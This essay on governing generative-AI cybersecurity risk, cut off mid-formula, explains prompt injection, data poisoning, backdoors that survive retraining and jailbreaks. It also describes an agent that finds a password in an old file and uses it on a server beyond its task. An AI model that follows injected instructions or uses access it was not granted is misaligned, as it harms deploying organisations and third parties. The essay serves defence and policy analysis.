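# Governing the cybersecurity risks of generative AI before harm occurs

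## What security risks does generative AI create, and why do they keep changing?

Generative AI is artificial intelligence that produces text, code, images or actions from patterns learned in training. Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data against unauthorised access, disruption and damage. People attack generative AI systems and use them to attack others, and some of these systems have broken into other computer systems without being directed to. Governments, standards bodies and companies respond with governance frameworks, which set out duties, safeguards, checks and decision rights for managing a risk and may be voluntary or legally binding.

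Security measures have usually lagged behind new technology. According to the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), people rushed to connect computers in the late 1990s faster than security practice developed, and it took major incidents to bring about secure coding methods, reporting duties and cyber insurance. Under a proactive framework, the people responsible instead set rules in advance for acting on a measured or forecast risk before harm occurs.

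The best-known generative models are large language models, which produce text. Each consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights". The developer adjusts these numbers using enormous quantities of text until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Further training on worked examples and human ratings makes the model more useful and curbs harmful output, but it doesn't reliably remove what the model learned earlier. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that attackers can target this later training to bring harmful abilities back (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

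An AI agent is a generative model connected to tools that let it act on other systems as well as answer questions. It works in a loop. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools, the model writes text naming a tool and a command, and the software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. An agent that writes code may open files, change them and run programs dozens of times before anyone looks at the outcome.

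A generative AI system usually involves several parties. When a clinic offers its patients a booking assistant, for example, one company, the developer, has trained the model, and another, the host, runs it on its servers. The clinic is the deploying organisation, which connects the model to its calendar and records. The patient who types a request is the user. A doctor whose home address is in those records is an affected third party, who may not know that the assistant exists. Vassilev and colleagues observe that generative AI splits this work among organisations more than earlier AI did. A weakness in one widely used model can therefore reach many applications, and each application adds weaknesses of its own. The clinic cannot inspect the model's training, and the developer may not know what the clinic has connected to the model.

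US federal documents use the term "Super Intelligence" (SI) for AI. President Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with the new term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that SI covers exactly the technologies that the existing statute defines as AI. The term does not denote any level of ability, whereas the industry uses "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond that of humans. Giella found agencies mixing the old and new terms, sometimes on the same web page.

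### Attacks on the AI system

Specialists divide the risks in different ways. The National Academies classify them by whether AI is the attacker's tool, the defender's tool or the target. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, separate harmful content, attacks on models and the operational risks of agents. For governance, it is more useful to divide the risks by where the harmful intention comes from, because that largely determines who can stop the harm. An attacker may act against the people who run an AI system, a user may use a system to harm someone else, or an agent may do damage that nobody intended.

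Of the attacks on the system itself, prompt injection is the most specific to language models. The attacker gets untrusted text into the model's input, and the model follows it instead of instructions from the developer or deploying organisation. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in material the model will later process, such as a web page or an email. For example, an incoming email might contain an instruction to forward the day's appointments, which the clinic's assistant then follows.

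The weakness is in the design of language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes a visitor's typed text as a command. Developers can mark the untrusted part with labels and warnings, which helps somewhat, but these are part of the same text.

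Data poisoning happens earlier, when an adversary gains control of part of the training data and uses it to change how the finished model behaves, for example so that a coding assistant suggests insecure code. Developers collect training text from all over the internet, which gives attackers many places to plant bad data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens. According to a 2025 NIST presentation, poisoning only about 0.001% of the data can induce failures. At 11 trillion tokens, that would be 110 million tokens, which would take an attacker real work to plant, but filtering a collection of that size for relatively few bad samples is even harder.

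Weight theft is the copying of a model's parameters without permission, as when an employee sends the files to an outside server. Attackers can also try to reconstruct a model by querying it many times, which is called model extraction. Vassilev and colleagues report research showing that exact extraction is impossible and that building even a working equivalent generally takes too much computation to be practical, although one team recovered part of the internals of commercial language models this way. Breaking into the place where the weights are stored seems a likelier way to get a whole model. A thief who succeeds has the model without the developer's monitoring or terms of use, and can study it for further weaknesses.

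The last route is through suppliers. Few organisations build everything themselves, and a compromised supplier can pass on a bad dataset, software component or model. For example, a company might download a free model with a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally until a certain phrase appears in its input. Retraining doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Researchers have built some that survive both a customer's fine-tuning and additional safety training.

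### Attacks by people who use AI

In this group the AI system may work exactly as its developer built it. The harm comes from the user's purpose. (Some users first need a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the restrictions on a model's output. That is an attack on the system in the service of an attack on somebody else.)

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, describes two recent cases in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). In one, a person or group with little skill used several commercial generative AI services to run a widespread attack in February 2026. The attackers reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices. The passwords were weak, and the owners had not turned on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

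In June 2026 investigators found a malware laboratory whose operator had set multiple AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The agents' tasks were to find new techniques in published security research, match them to known catalogues of attack methods, try them in test environments and report the results.

GAO drew both cases from industry reporting, and two cases can't show how much AI adds to what attackers could have done without it. In February, AI seems to have made up for the attackers' lack of skill, but basic security practice would have closed the openings they used. The June operation is more worrying for defenders who already do the basics, because its purpose was to get past their tools, and AI agents did the lengthy trial and error this requires.

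Generative AI also changes fraud. Zhang and colleagues point out that decades of training taught staff to spot phishing (messages that trick the recipient into giving up passwords or money) by its bad spelling and generic greetings. Language models remove those clues. Recognizing a voice is also a less reliable way to confirm who is speaking than it was, since one system could imitate a speaker from three seconds of recorded audio.

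Defenders also use generative AI to scan source code for flaws and sift network traffic, but the National Academies expect attackers to gain more in the near term. Attackers can automate the search for the one way in they need, while defenders have to cover every system and still have to coordinate people to install each fix and make sure nothing else breaks.

### Actions that nobody instructed

An agent can also cause a breach when no attacker is involved. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a failing program, but the repair needs access that the agent lacks. The agent comes across a password in an old file, uses it to log in to another department's server without authorisation, and finishes the repair. AI agents caused real breaches in 2026.

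Older security thinking is less useful here. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and they expressly leave out flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Zhang and colleagues come closer, listing file access, password retrieval, code execution and financial operations among the things an agent may do before a human reviewer can step in. But most of their analysis concerns outsiders who hijack agents, which belongs with prompt injection. An action caused by an attacker looks the same on the server's log as one the agent took without an attacker. Investigators will often have to work out which happened, and the remedy depends on the answer. Better filtering of incoming text would do nothing about the password in the old file, while tighter permissions would help in both cases.

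### Why the risks keep changing

The obvious reason these risks keep changing is that developers often release new model versions, and the models' cyber abilities have grown quickly. A security evaluation describes one version at one moment. Vassilev and colleagues warn that its result may stop being valid when the model improves or, even if the model hasn't changed, when someone discovers a new kind of attack.

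The deploying organisation also changes the risk when it connects a new tool or grants a new permission. A booking assistant that can only answer questions can leak the records it has access to. If the same model can also send email, a successful prompt injection can make it send those records outside the organisation. Connecting tools has become easy. Zhang and colleagues count more than 10,000 public servers that offer tools to models through one shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. They argue that defences designed for systems that take in and return text can't simply be reused once a model can act. If they are right, a new permission deserves as much scrutiny as a new model.

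Generative AI is also getting cheaper to use. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cost $2.50 per million input tokens in the first half of 2026, and a smaller version cost $0.75. At the lower price, processing 2,000 tokens of background on each of 10,000 people costs about $15, not including the charge for output. Fraudsters therefore hardly have to choose, as they once did, between sending crude messages to many people and careful ones to a few.

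The risks also change as abilities spread to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run or alter them. Meta reported in March 2025 that people had downloaded its open-weight Llama models more than a billion times, and the Chinese Qwen family has since become as important. A user can remove a model's refusals with fairly light retraining and run the result on personal hardware. No company can then see the requests, keep a record or close the account, and nobody can recall the model. An ability that a developer restricts today may later appear in an open-weight model. The National Academies therefore treat limits on access as a way to gain time, and doubt that they will last.

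### Rules written for predictable programs

Much of software security assumes that a program does the same thing each time, so engineers test and approve a version, then trust that approval until the code changes. GAO calls AI deterministic if it follows strict rules and its outputs are predictable. Generative models are nondeterministic, meaning the same input can give different outputs, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and the software normally picks one partly at random.

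Testing can miss rare failures. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in one out of every 1,000 runs of a task, and that the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ test runs include no forbidden action is $0.999^n$, which is about 90% for 100 runs. An organisation that then runs the task 10,000 times a day should expect ten forbidden actions daily. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 consecutive runs without a forbidden action, and the result would apply only to that task and that version of the agent.

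Even this is optimistic, because attackers search for inputs that work rather than picking them at random. Switching off the randomness would not be enough either. The same words might then always produce the same answer, but a slight rewording could produce a different one, and no tester can try every wording. The National Academies' phrase, a lack of behavioural guarantees, therefore describes the problem better than "nondeterministic".

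Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software, where a programmer can usually trace a fault to particular lines, correct them and confirm the correction. A model's faults lie somewhere in its billions of parameters. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that ordinary vulnerability scanning catches some problems in the AI supply chain, but that finding problems such as planted backdoors requires new methods.

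The old security rules are still needed. An AI system is still software, with passwords, servers and access lists around the model, and the February attack succeeded through failures that any security manual covers. But approving the model once and then relying on it no longer works. Vassilev and colleagues suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that a bad output can do little damage. GAO's options for policymakers are similar and include human authorisation for consequential actions, a rule-based fallback for critical security functions, and keeping autonomous and nondeterministic AI out of consequential functions until someone has certified it. Certification will be the hardest of these, because GAO also reports that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence, so a certifier has no agreed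 standard to apply.

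## What must a framework contain to act before harm occurs?

Governments have mostly regulated technology reactively, writing rules after an accident or a build-up of damage has shown what to forbid. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016) describes this pattern in car pollution, where regulators made manufacturers clean up only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Parson thinks pollution controls more or less caught up in the end, and a reactive regulator has the advantage of knowing what went wrong. But catching up only works if the damage builds gradually and people can repair it, and no regulator can undo the theft or publication of a model's weights.

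In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) review more than 300 works. They call existing AI governance efforts "reactive and piecemeal" and find that defences fail to adapt to new threats. They blame a habit of treating governance as an afterthought.

### Why acting early is hard

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", because people and businesses have come to depend on the technology.

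Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many writers cite the dilemma but ignore Collingridge's proposed response, which was to favour decisions that are easy to correct. Collingridge called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost", and advised keeping several options open and avoiding large sunk investments. The control cost is fairly low when a developer runs a model on its own servers, because it can withdraw the model in an afternoon, but close to infinite when it publishes the weights, because it cannot withdraw them.

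Parson compared the dilemma with several decades of experience and found it real but not crippling. Civil aviation and nuclear power are complex systems whose rare disasters are hard to predict, yet Parson judges both to have good safety records. Engineers built in several layers of protection, a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment, and operators tracked even minor failures. Generative AI is harder to govern. Parson lists AI among the weakly defined technologies, whose uses are so varied that rules easily miss their target. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, resemble aviation in that few companies can train them, but this similarity ends when an open-weight model matches their capabilities.

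The law also lags behind technology, which the legal scholar Gary Marchant calls the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argues that technology is speeding up while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down, leaving some problems under obsolete rules and others under none. The European Union's AI Act nearly became an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add provisions for general-purpose models partway through. According to Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, the Act might have been largely ineffective for those models if they had taken off after it was enacted.

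Anticipatory governance is one answer to both problems. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) defines it as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage emerging technologies while that is still possible. For Guston, anticipation means preparing for several plausible futures rather than predicting one. It also means looking for options between going ahead and banning, such as licences, liability, standards and testing. The idea comes from nanotechnology, where Guston's centre combined scenario-writing, public deliberation and social scientists working in laboratories. Encouragingly, one scenario workshop, on a device for diagnosing disease before symptoms appear, led the scientists to change the focus of their research, although a workshop has no power to stop a technology's release.

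### Six requirements

A framework must meet six requirements to act before harm occurs, and each addresses a different way of failing. If knowledge of the risks tends to come late, someone has to measure and forecast them early, and collect reports of incidents and near-misses after release. If control gets harder with time, safeguards have to be ready before the public gets the model, and a named body needs the power to stop or delay the release. Because rule-making is slow, the people responsible should agree in advance on what will trigger action. Because early rules will be partly wrong, they need a date for revision.

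Without measurement and forecasting, the first sign of a dangerous ability may be an attack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) accepts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence for policy, alongside harm that has already occurred. Poor measurement can also falsely reassure people. A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may pass it with different prompts, further training or better tools, so testers have to work hard to get its best performance.

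Triggers set in advance have the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls X a "tripwire capability", and leading AI developers have adopted similar thresholds. Without a trigger, people get used to each new ability as it arrives. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines commitments a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as pausing development if AI showed deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and observes that models have since met or nearly met the conditions. Such triggers are easy to choose with hindsight, which is a good reason to write them down beforehand.

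If a model reaches a trigger before the company has built the required safeguards, the company must either release the model unprotected or hold it back for months, and commercial pressure favours release. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggests working backwards from the forecast, so that a company expecting the ability that sets off the trigger in two years can work out now how many security staff to hire.

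A framework must name a body to act on risks because, as *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) points out, discovering a risk is different from acting on it. An evaluator may send a worrying result to three departments, and each may assume another will deal with it. Even a department that wants to act may have no authority over the people who profit from the release.

Feedback covers incidents and near-misses, where a near-miss is an event that did no harm but foreseeably could have. Aviation's tracking of small failures is the model to copy, since disasters are too rare to be the only source of lessons. Bommasani and colleagues recommend reporting systems for AI because even perfectly designed safety policies won't prevent every serious harm. Without reports, testers keep checking only for the problems they thought of at the start.

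A framework needs scheduled revision to keep its other parts up to date. Parson argues that regulators must be able to loosen controls adopted under uncertainty as well as tighten them. Bommasani and colleagues add that regulators may have to replace the metric a threshold uses, not just change its value. For instance, a threshold based on computing power no longer indicates a model's ability if developers learn to get the same ability from much less computation. Without a fixed date for revision, regulators tend to wait for the next incident, which makes governance reactive again.

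### How the requirements form a loop

Suppose a company plans to release its next model in spring. In October its testers find that the current model completes one of ten exercises on a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attack and defence. They forecast that the next model will complete three to five. The company thinks six would be dangerous and sets its trigger at four to leave a margin for error. If the next model completes four or more, only vetted defenders will get access until the company's misuse monitoring and its storage of the weights have both passed an outside test. Engineers start work on both safeguards in October.

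In March the new model completes five exercises. The monitoring passes its test, but the outside testers find a flaw in the storage. A release board that doesn't answer to the head of product delays even the vetted release by five weeks while engineers fix the flaw.

In May, one of the vetted users reports that the model, working as an agent, found a password in an old file and tried it on a server outside its task. The server refused the login, so this was a near-miss. The cyber range had no stray passwords, so it could not have revealed this behaviour. At the review scheduled for June, the testers add stray passwords to the range, run the exercises again, and lower the trigger for the next model to three. The October forecast will start from the new test.

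### A design borrowed from banking

A single company can run this loop and still miss a danger building up at several companies at once. In July 2026, Mehta proposed an early-warning system for the whole sector. It covers the models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell and largely escape regulation. The system is modeled on Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Those rules require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets and let regulators demand extra during a credit boom.

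The first of the proposal's two layers covers reporting and response. Company evaluators, outside researchers and government testers send a government coordinator reports of dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and hidden faults such as backdoors. The coordinator sorts the reports by severity and passes them to one of four expert groups, each with a response plan written beforehand. It also looks for patterns that no single company could see, such as the same jailbreak working on models from two developers.

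The second layer sets "buffers", which are restrictions and testing duties that increase with risk. Three numbers determine them. The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk, estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

$$\mathrm{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

$C$ is the amount of computation used to train the model. $A$ is the model's autonomy and $R$ is its reach into other systems, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the sector. The second number is the hours of expert testing, weighted less when the testers lack independence or full access. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

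Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent, Model X, with $C = 3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, $A = 0.70$ and $R = 0.15$. Their product is $3.15 \times 10^{25}$, below the strictest tier's threshold of $5 \times 10^{25}$. But because the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, the coordinator uses the top of each uncertainty range, $A = 0.85$ and $R = 0.25$. This raises the product to about $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ and puts Model X in the strictest tier. Testers have spent 1,680 hours on the model, but most of them work for the company, so after weighting only 588 hours count towards the required 1,000. Its safety score is 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The company must therefore stop the agent from writing code into a pipeline that feeds production systems, and may not give it more users or tools until independent evaluators have examined it.

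As proposed, this design meets nearly all of the six requirements. It combines measurements over a recent period of weeks to a few quarters, which are harder to game than a single reading, with preset triggers that immediately tighten controls. It also schedules a review of the reporting rules at least once a year. Its weak point is authority, because Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot and neither of the two US agencies suggested as coordinators can currently compel a company to report or to stop.

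The proposal contains no experiments, and all its thresholds are illustrative. Its relative scales also look like a mistake. If another company builds an agent twice as autonomous as today's leader, Model X's autonomy score halves and its total drops to about $3.2 \times 10^{25}$, which takes it out of the strictest tier even though it is just as dangerous as before. Regulators could lower the tier boundary to compensate, but only if they noticed the problem.

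Mehta acknowledges other problems. Banks gamed their risk figures, and AI companies would have the same incentive. A government could misuse the reports to coerce companies. AI has no equivalent of a central bank that can flood the system with money after the buffers fail. Mehta also raises the objection that the metrics are "estimates layered on estimates" and might give false assurance. Mehta answers that pilot exercises would calibrate the metrics or prove them wrong, but nobody has reported such a pilot yet.

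### Does acting early mean regulating guesses?

One objection to proactive governance in general is that rules made before harm occurs rest on forecasts, which may be wrong. Companies would then pay for safeguards against dangers that never appear, and large companies could absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

A framework can meet much of the objection by requiring expensive safeguards only for models that tests show to have dangerous abilities. This depends far less on forecasts than requiring safeguards for every model. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sees it as a possible compromise between people who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who expect them late or never. If the sceptics are right, the policy will cost little more than the tests.

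Guesswork remains in choosing the threshold, judging whether the test would detect the ability, and deciding which safeguards are sufficient. A margin for error, like the company's trigger at four instead of six, makes false alarms more likely. But a false alarm and a missed danger differ in what Collingridge calls control cost. A company can end an unnecessary delay next week, but it can't take back published weights, so it makes sense to demand less evidence for a short delay than for a permanent ban.

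Waiting for firmer proof has also worked badly before. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall that calls for more evidence helped to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. Because they value evidence highly, they want the first regulations to produce it by making risks easier to identify and study. Duties to test models and report incidents do this without committing anyone to a view of how dangerous AI will become. A harder objection is that rules experts can adjust quickly are less legitimate because they shift power from elected legislatures to experts, as Parson admits. Conditional triggers do not prevent that shift.

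### How often should the rules change?

Reuel and Undheim propose adaptive governance, an approach from environmental management in which rules and technology develop together. Traditional governance, as they describe it, is slow, static and run by a small set of actors. They want standing government committees, with outside experts, to review technical progress. Laws would include preset rounds of revision and a faster route for adopting the committees' recommendations, and companies would have to report AI incidents to a central register. The case for the traditional approach is that companies can plan around stable duties, auditors can check them, and courts can enforce them. Reuel and Undheim concede much of this. They list thin oversight, shallow analysis, uncertainty for business and capture by industry as risks of their own approach, and propose regular review dates and transition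 periods to limit the uncertainty.

*Generative AI governance for cybersecurity* (Casamassa, Wang and Masialeti, 2025), a paper for the International Association for Computer Information Systems, recommends that medium and large firms combine three existing frameworks rather than adopt a new one. It argues that a new governance framework would add to the difficulty of adopting generative AI, especially when managers and technical staff lack expertise in a technology that keeps changing. COBIT 2019, from the IT auditors' association ISACA, would link technology to business goals and measure performance. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 would organise security work, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework would cover risks specific to AI.

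This is sensible advice for a firm that has auditors trained in COBIT and no AI specialists. The two papers partly address different problems, though, since Reuel and Undheim write about governing a society and Casamassa and colleagues about governing a firm. The IACIS paper is also purely conceptual and does not test the combination in any organisation. It describes version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework as having five functions when it has six, leaving out "Govern".

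A bigger problem is timing. To show how a firm would keep improving, Casamassa and colleagues describe one that notices a rise in successful phishing and then changes its staff training. That is a good habit, but the firm acts after the attacks have succeeded. Nothing in their proposal tells it what to do when a supplier's next model turns out to be far more capable than the last, and a firm that reviews its controls once a year could go through several models between reviews. Casamassa and colleagues seem to accept that their approach is temporary, since they call it a "stepping stone" to adaptive governance. (There are also mathematical proofs about what fixed rules cannot guarantee, but the practical case doesn't depend on them.)

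Much of the dispute goes away if the duties stay stable and only the numbers change. A legislature can require developers to test models before release and leave that requirement alone for a decade, while a technical body updates the tests and pass marks every few months. Existing law already does some of this. The EU's AI Act sets a computing threshold that the European Commission can amend without a new law, so Reuel and Undheim are mistaken when they criticise the Act for having no provision for updating it. Firms could keep the frameworks their auditors know and take the changing numbers from outside. But a firm that only buys a model can refuse to install it and can't keep it from anyone else, so it would still depend on others to delay a dangerous release.

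## Can a fixed set of rules keep a generative AI system secure?

Organisations usually revise their security rules because models change and attackers learn. There may also be a mathematical reason to revise them, which would apply even if models and attackers stayed the same. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters meant to block forbidden requests, can stop every forbidden prompt. In June 2026, NIST, where Vassilev works, used this argument to recommend that organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the proof.

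### Vassilev's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms, if a machine can list them and they cover basic arithmetic, leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. Gregory Chaitin published a version in 1974 about the lengths of computer programs. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a typical string of a million random bits has no pattern to exploit, so no program that prints it is much shorter than the string itself. Chaitin found that, beyond a certain length, a given set of axioms can't prove that any particular string lacks a much shorter program.

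Vassilev applies the idea to prompts. Let $\Pi$ be a policy that forbids some prompts. Let $C_\Pi$ be a checker, which takes a statement $T_\Pi$ and a proposed proof $p$, and returns 1 only if $p$ really proves $T_\Pi$. According to Theorem 2, for every such checker there is a true statement $T_\Pi$ with

$$C_\Pi(T_\Pi, p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The proof goes like this:

1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt.
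2. Choose a large number $n$. Only finitely many programs are $n$ bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many forbidden prompts it is true that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than $n$ bits.
3. Write a program that searches through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of that statement.
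4. This search program is short. If $n$ is a million, writing it down takes about 20 bits, and the rest of the program might take 10,000. If the search ever succeeded, a program of about 10,020 bits would output a prompt that needs more than a million. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can't prove the statement for any of the prompts for which it is true.

Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy".

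### The gap in the argument

That conclusion doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, but a filter only has to check whether the policy forbids the prompt. Suppose a clinic forbids its booking assistant to process any prompt containing the word "refund". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the theorem applies. For a large enough $n$, no checker can prove that any of them needs a program longer than $n$ bits, but a simple word search still blocks them all.

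The proof even assumes something very close to a perfect filter. Its search program has to go through all the forbidden prompts up to a given length before moving on to longer ones. The same procedure could screen a new prompt by listing the forbidden prompts of that length and checking whether the new one is among them. Letting the search generate forbidden prompts one at a time in any order could repair this step, but the unprovable statement would still be about program length.

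A filter that blocks every prompt is useless, but it never misses a forbidden one. Any proof that guardrails must fail therefore needs a premise about usefulness, and Vassilev's proof has none.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, supply one, although they don't present their work as a reply to Vassilev. They study filters on a model's outputs, and call a guard "exact" if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce any finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches the right verdict in finite time. An exact guard would itself be such a procedure. A guard that made only finitely many mistakes could be made exact with a list of exceptions, so under an undecidable policy every guard makes infinitely many mistakes.

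A filter can always check whether text contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it would ever perform a harmful action. A guard that blocks all such harmful code must also block infinitely many harmless programs.

A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still be wrong about only a tiny share of the outputs it checks in practice. For any fixed pattern of use, Amer and colleagues show that some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired, though for an undecidable policy no general method can build such guards. Capping the length of outputs also makes an exact guard possible in principle, because the forbidden outputs then form a finite list. But that list would be impractically long, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible texts of just 20 tokens.

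Nobody seems to have published a critique of Vassilev's proof. In the one published follow-up, *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) asks whether a verifier can certify all behaviour that complies with a policy. Hasan adds the premise that compliant cases make up a substantial share of all possible cases, but the gap remains. The unprovable statement is now "this case complies, and no program of $n$ bits or fewer outputs it", and its second half alone can make it unprovable. If a policy allowed everything, a verifier could certify every case at once, but the joint statement would still have no proof for large $n$.

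### NIST's case for monitoring and updating

NIST publicised the result in a news release on 9 June 2026, a month after the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's paper. The agency presented the theorem as proof that some prompt will always defeat an AI system's guardrails, and urged organisations to abandon "one and done" security. It recommended that red teams (testers who play the attacker) constantly search for new adversarial prompts, and that developers update the guardrails against each one they find. It also advised organisations to limit the damage and recover quickly "when, not if" an attack succeeds.

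Vassilev also cites a large public competition in which most single attacks failed, but almost every AI agent broke its rules once attackers had tried often enough. This is better evidence for updating the rules than Gödel's theorem, which the advice doesn't depend on. Updating can also force an attacker to start searching again, because a prompt that worked against the old rules may fail against the new ones.

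NIST's stated goal is for defenders to keep improving until finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford. No theorem establishes whether defenders can reach this goal, and one of Vassilev's own observations makes it look difficult. Once attackers find a weakness in one company's system, somebody usually exploits it soon afterwards in other systems that share it. An attacker can therefore spread the cost of the search over many victims, while each victim sees only its own losses and may spend too little on defence.

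### Rulebooks for programs that AI writes

AI agents write programs and run them, so someone has to decide which programs may run. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper that checks each program before it runs against two rulebooks, one for permitted programs and one for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, to show that a program performs a forbidden operation, it is enough to identify the step where it does so, because the checker can run the program to that step and confirm it.

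The proof rests on the halting problem, Alan Turing's discovery that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) gives the standard argument that if such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. More computing power doesn't help. But the limit only rules out a method that works for all programs, and many individual programs are easy to judge.

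A program might search for a solution to a puzzle and perform the forbidden operation only if it finds one. Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A rulebook that could certify every safe program of this kind could also identify every computation that never stops, which Turing's result rules out. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, the program looks for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes. It passed every test of up to a million steps, but nobody can currently certify it as safe because Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is unproven.

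Pérez-Acle compares three kinds of rule:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Response: eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first $T$ steps | Yes, at a cost of about $T$ steps | Yes, at a cost of about $T$ steps |

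Safety violations are easy to detect because once the forbidden operation has happened, nothing later undoes it. A confidentiality breach may consist of one version of the output stopping, and an observer can't tell whether a program has stopped or is just slow. Observation also can't settle whether a program meets a requirement to answer every request, because an unanswered request might still get an answer later, and a program that has answered every request so far might ignore the next.

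Adding rules won't let a rulebook clear every safe program while clearing no unsafe ones. For any rulebook that never clears an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches the rulebook for its own clearance and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Clearing this program would make it unsafe, so the rulebook can't include it. The program therefore never finds a clearance and is safe, even though the rulebook doesn't clear it, and it is only slightly longer than the rulebook. Someone can add it by hand, but the same construction then produces another safe program that the new rulebook doesn't clear.

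### Time limits and ordinary programs

Most real systems stop a program after a set time, which makes all three rules checkable. The gatekeeper can run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, until the time is up. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. An attacker can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early is wrong. A quick check of the code can still be useful, but for some programs it must be wrong or inconclusive.

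Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs built this way, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was right at every limit. The other seven, including one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, were wrong at every limit.

Random programs were much less troublesome. Only 1.6% of the 2.2 million tested, which were between 4 and 24 instructions long, were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. The confidentiality tests, by contrast, still rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs no matter how many steps the tests ran. In the cases Pérez-Acle examined, each program published the same endless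 sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so the two outputs never matched when compared.

These percentages don't carry over to AI agents, whose code is nothing like a random sequence of instructions. The contrast between the two experiments matters more, because it shows that testing can fail completely on programs designed to defeat it, even if it works well on others. Security planning has to account for programs designed this way.

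### Approve a list and watch the rest

A gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Let $O$ be the programs it is obliged to admit, $P$ all the programs that comply with the rules, and $A$ the ones it actually admits. It does its job if

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P,$$

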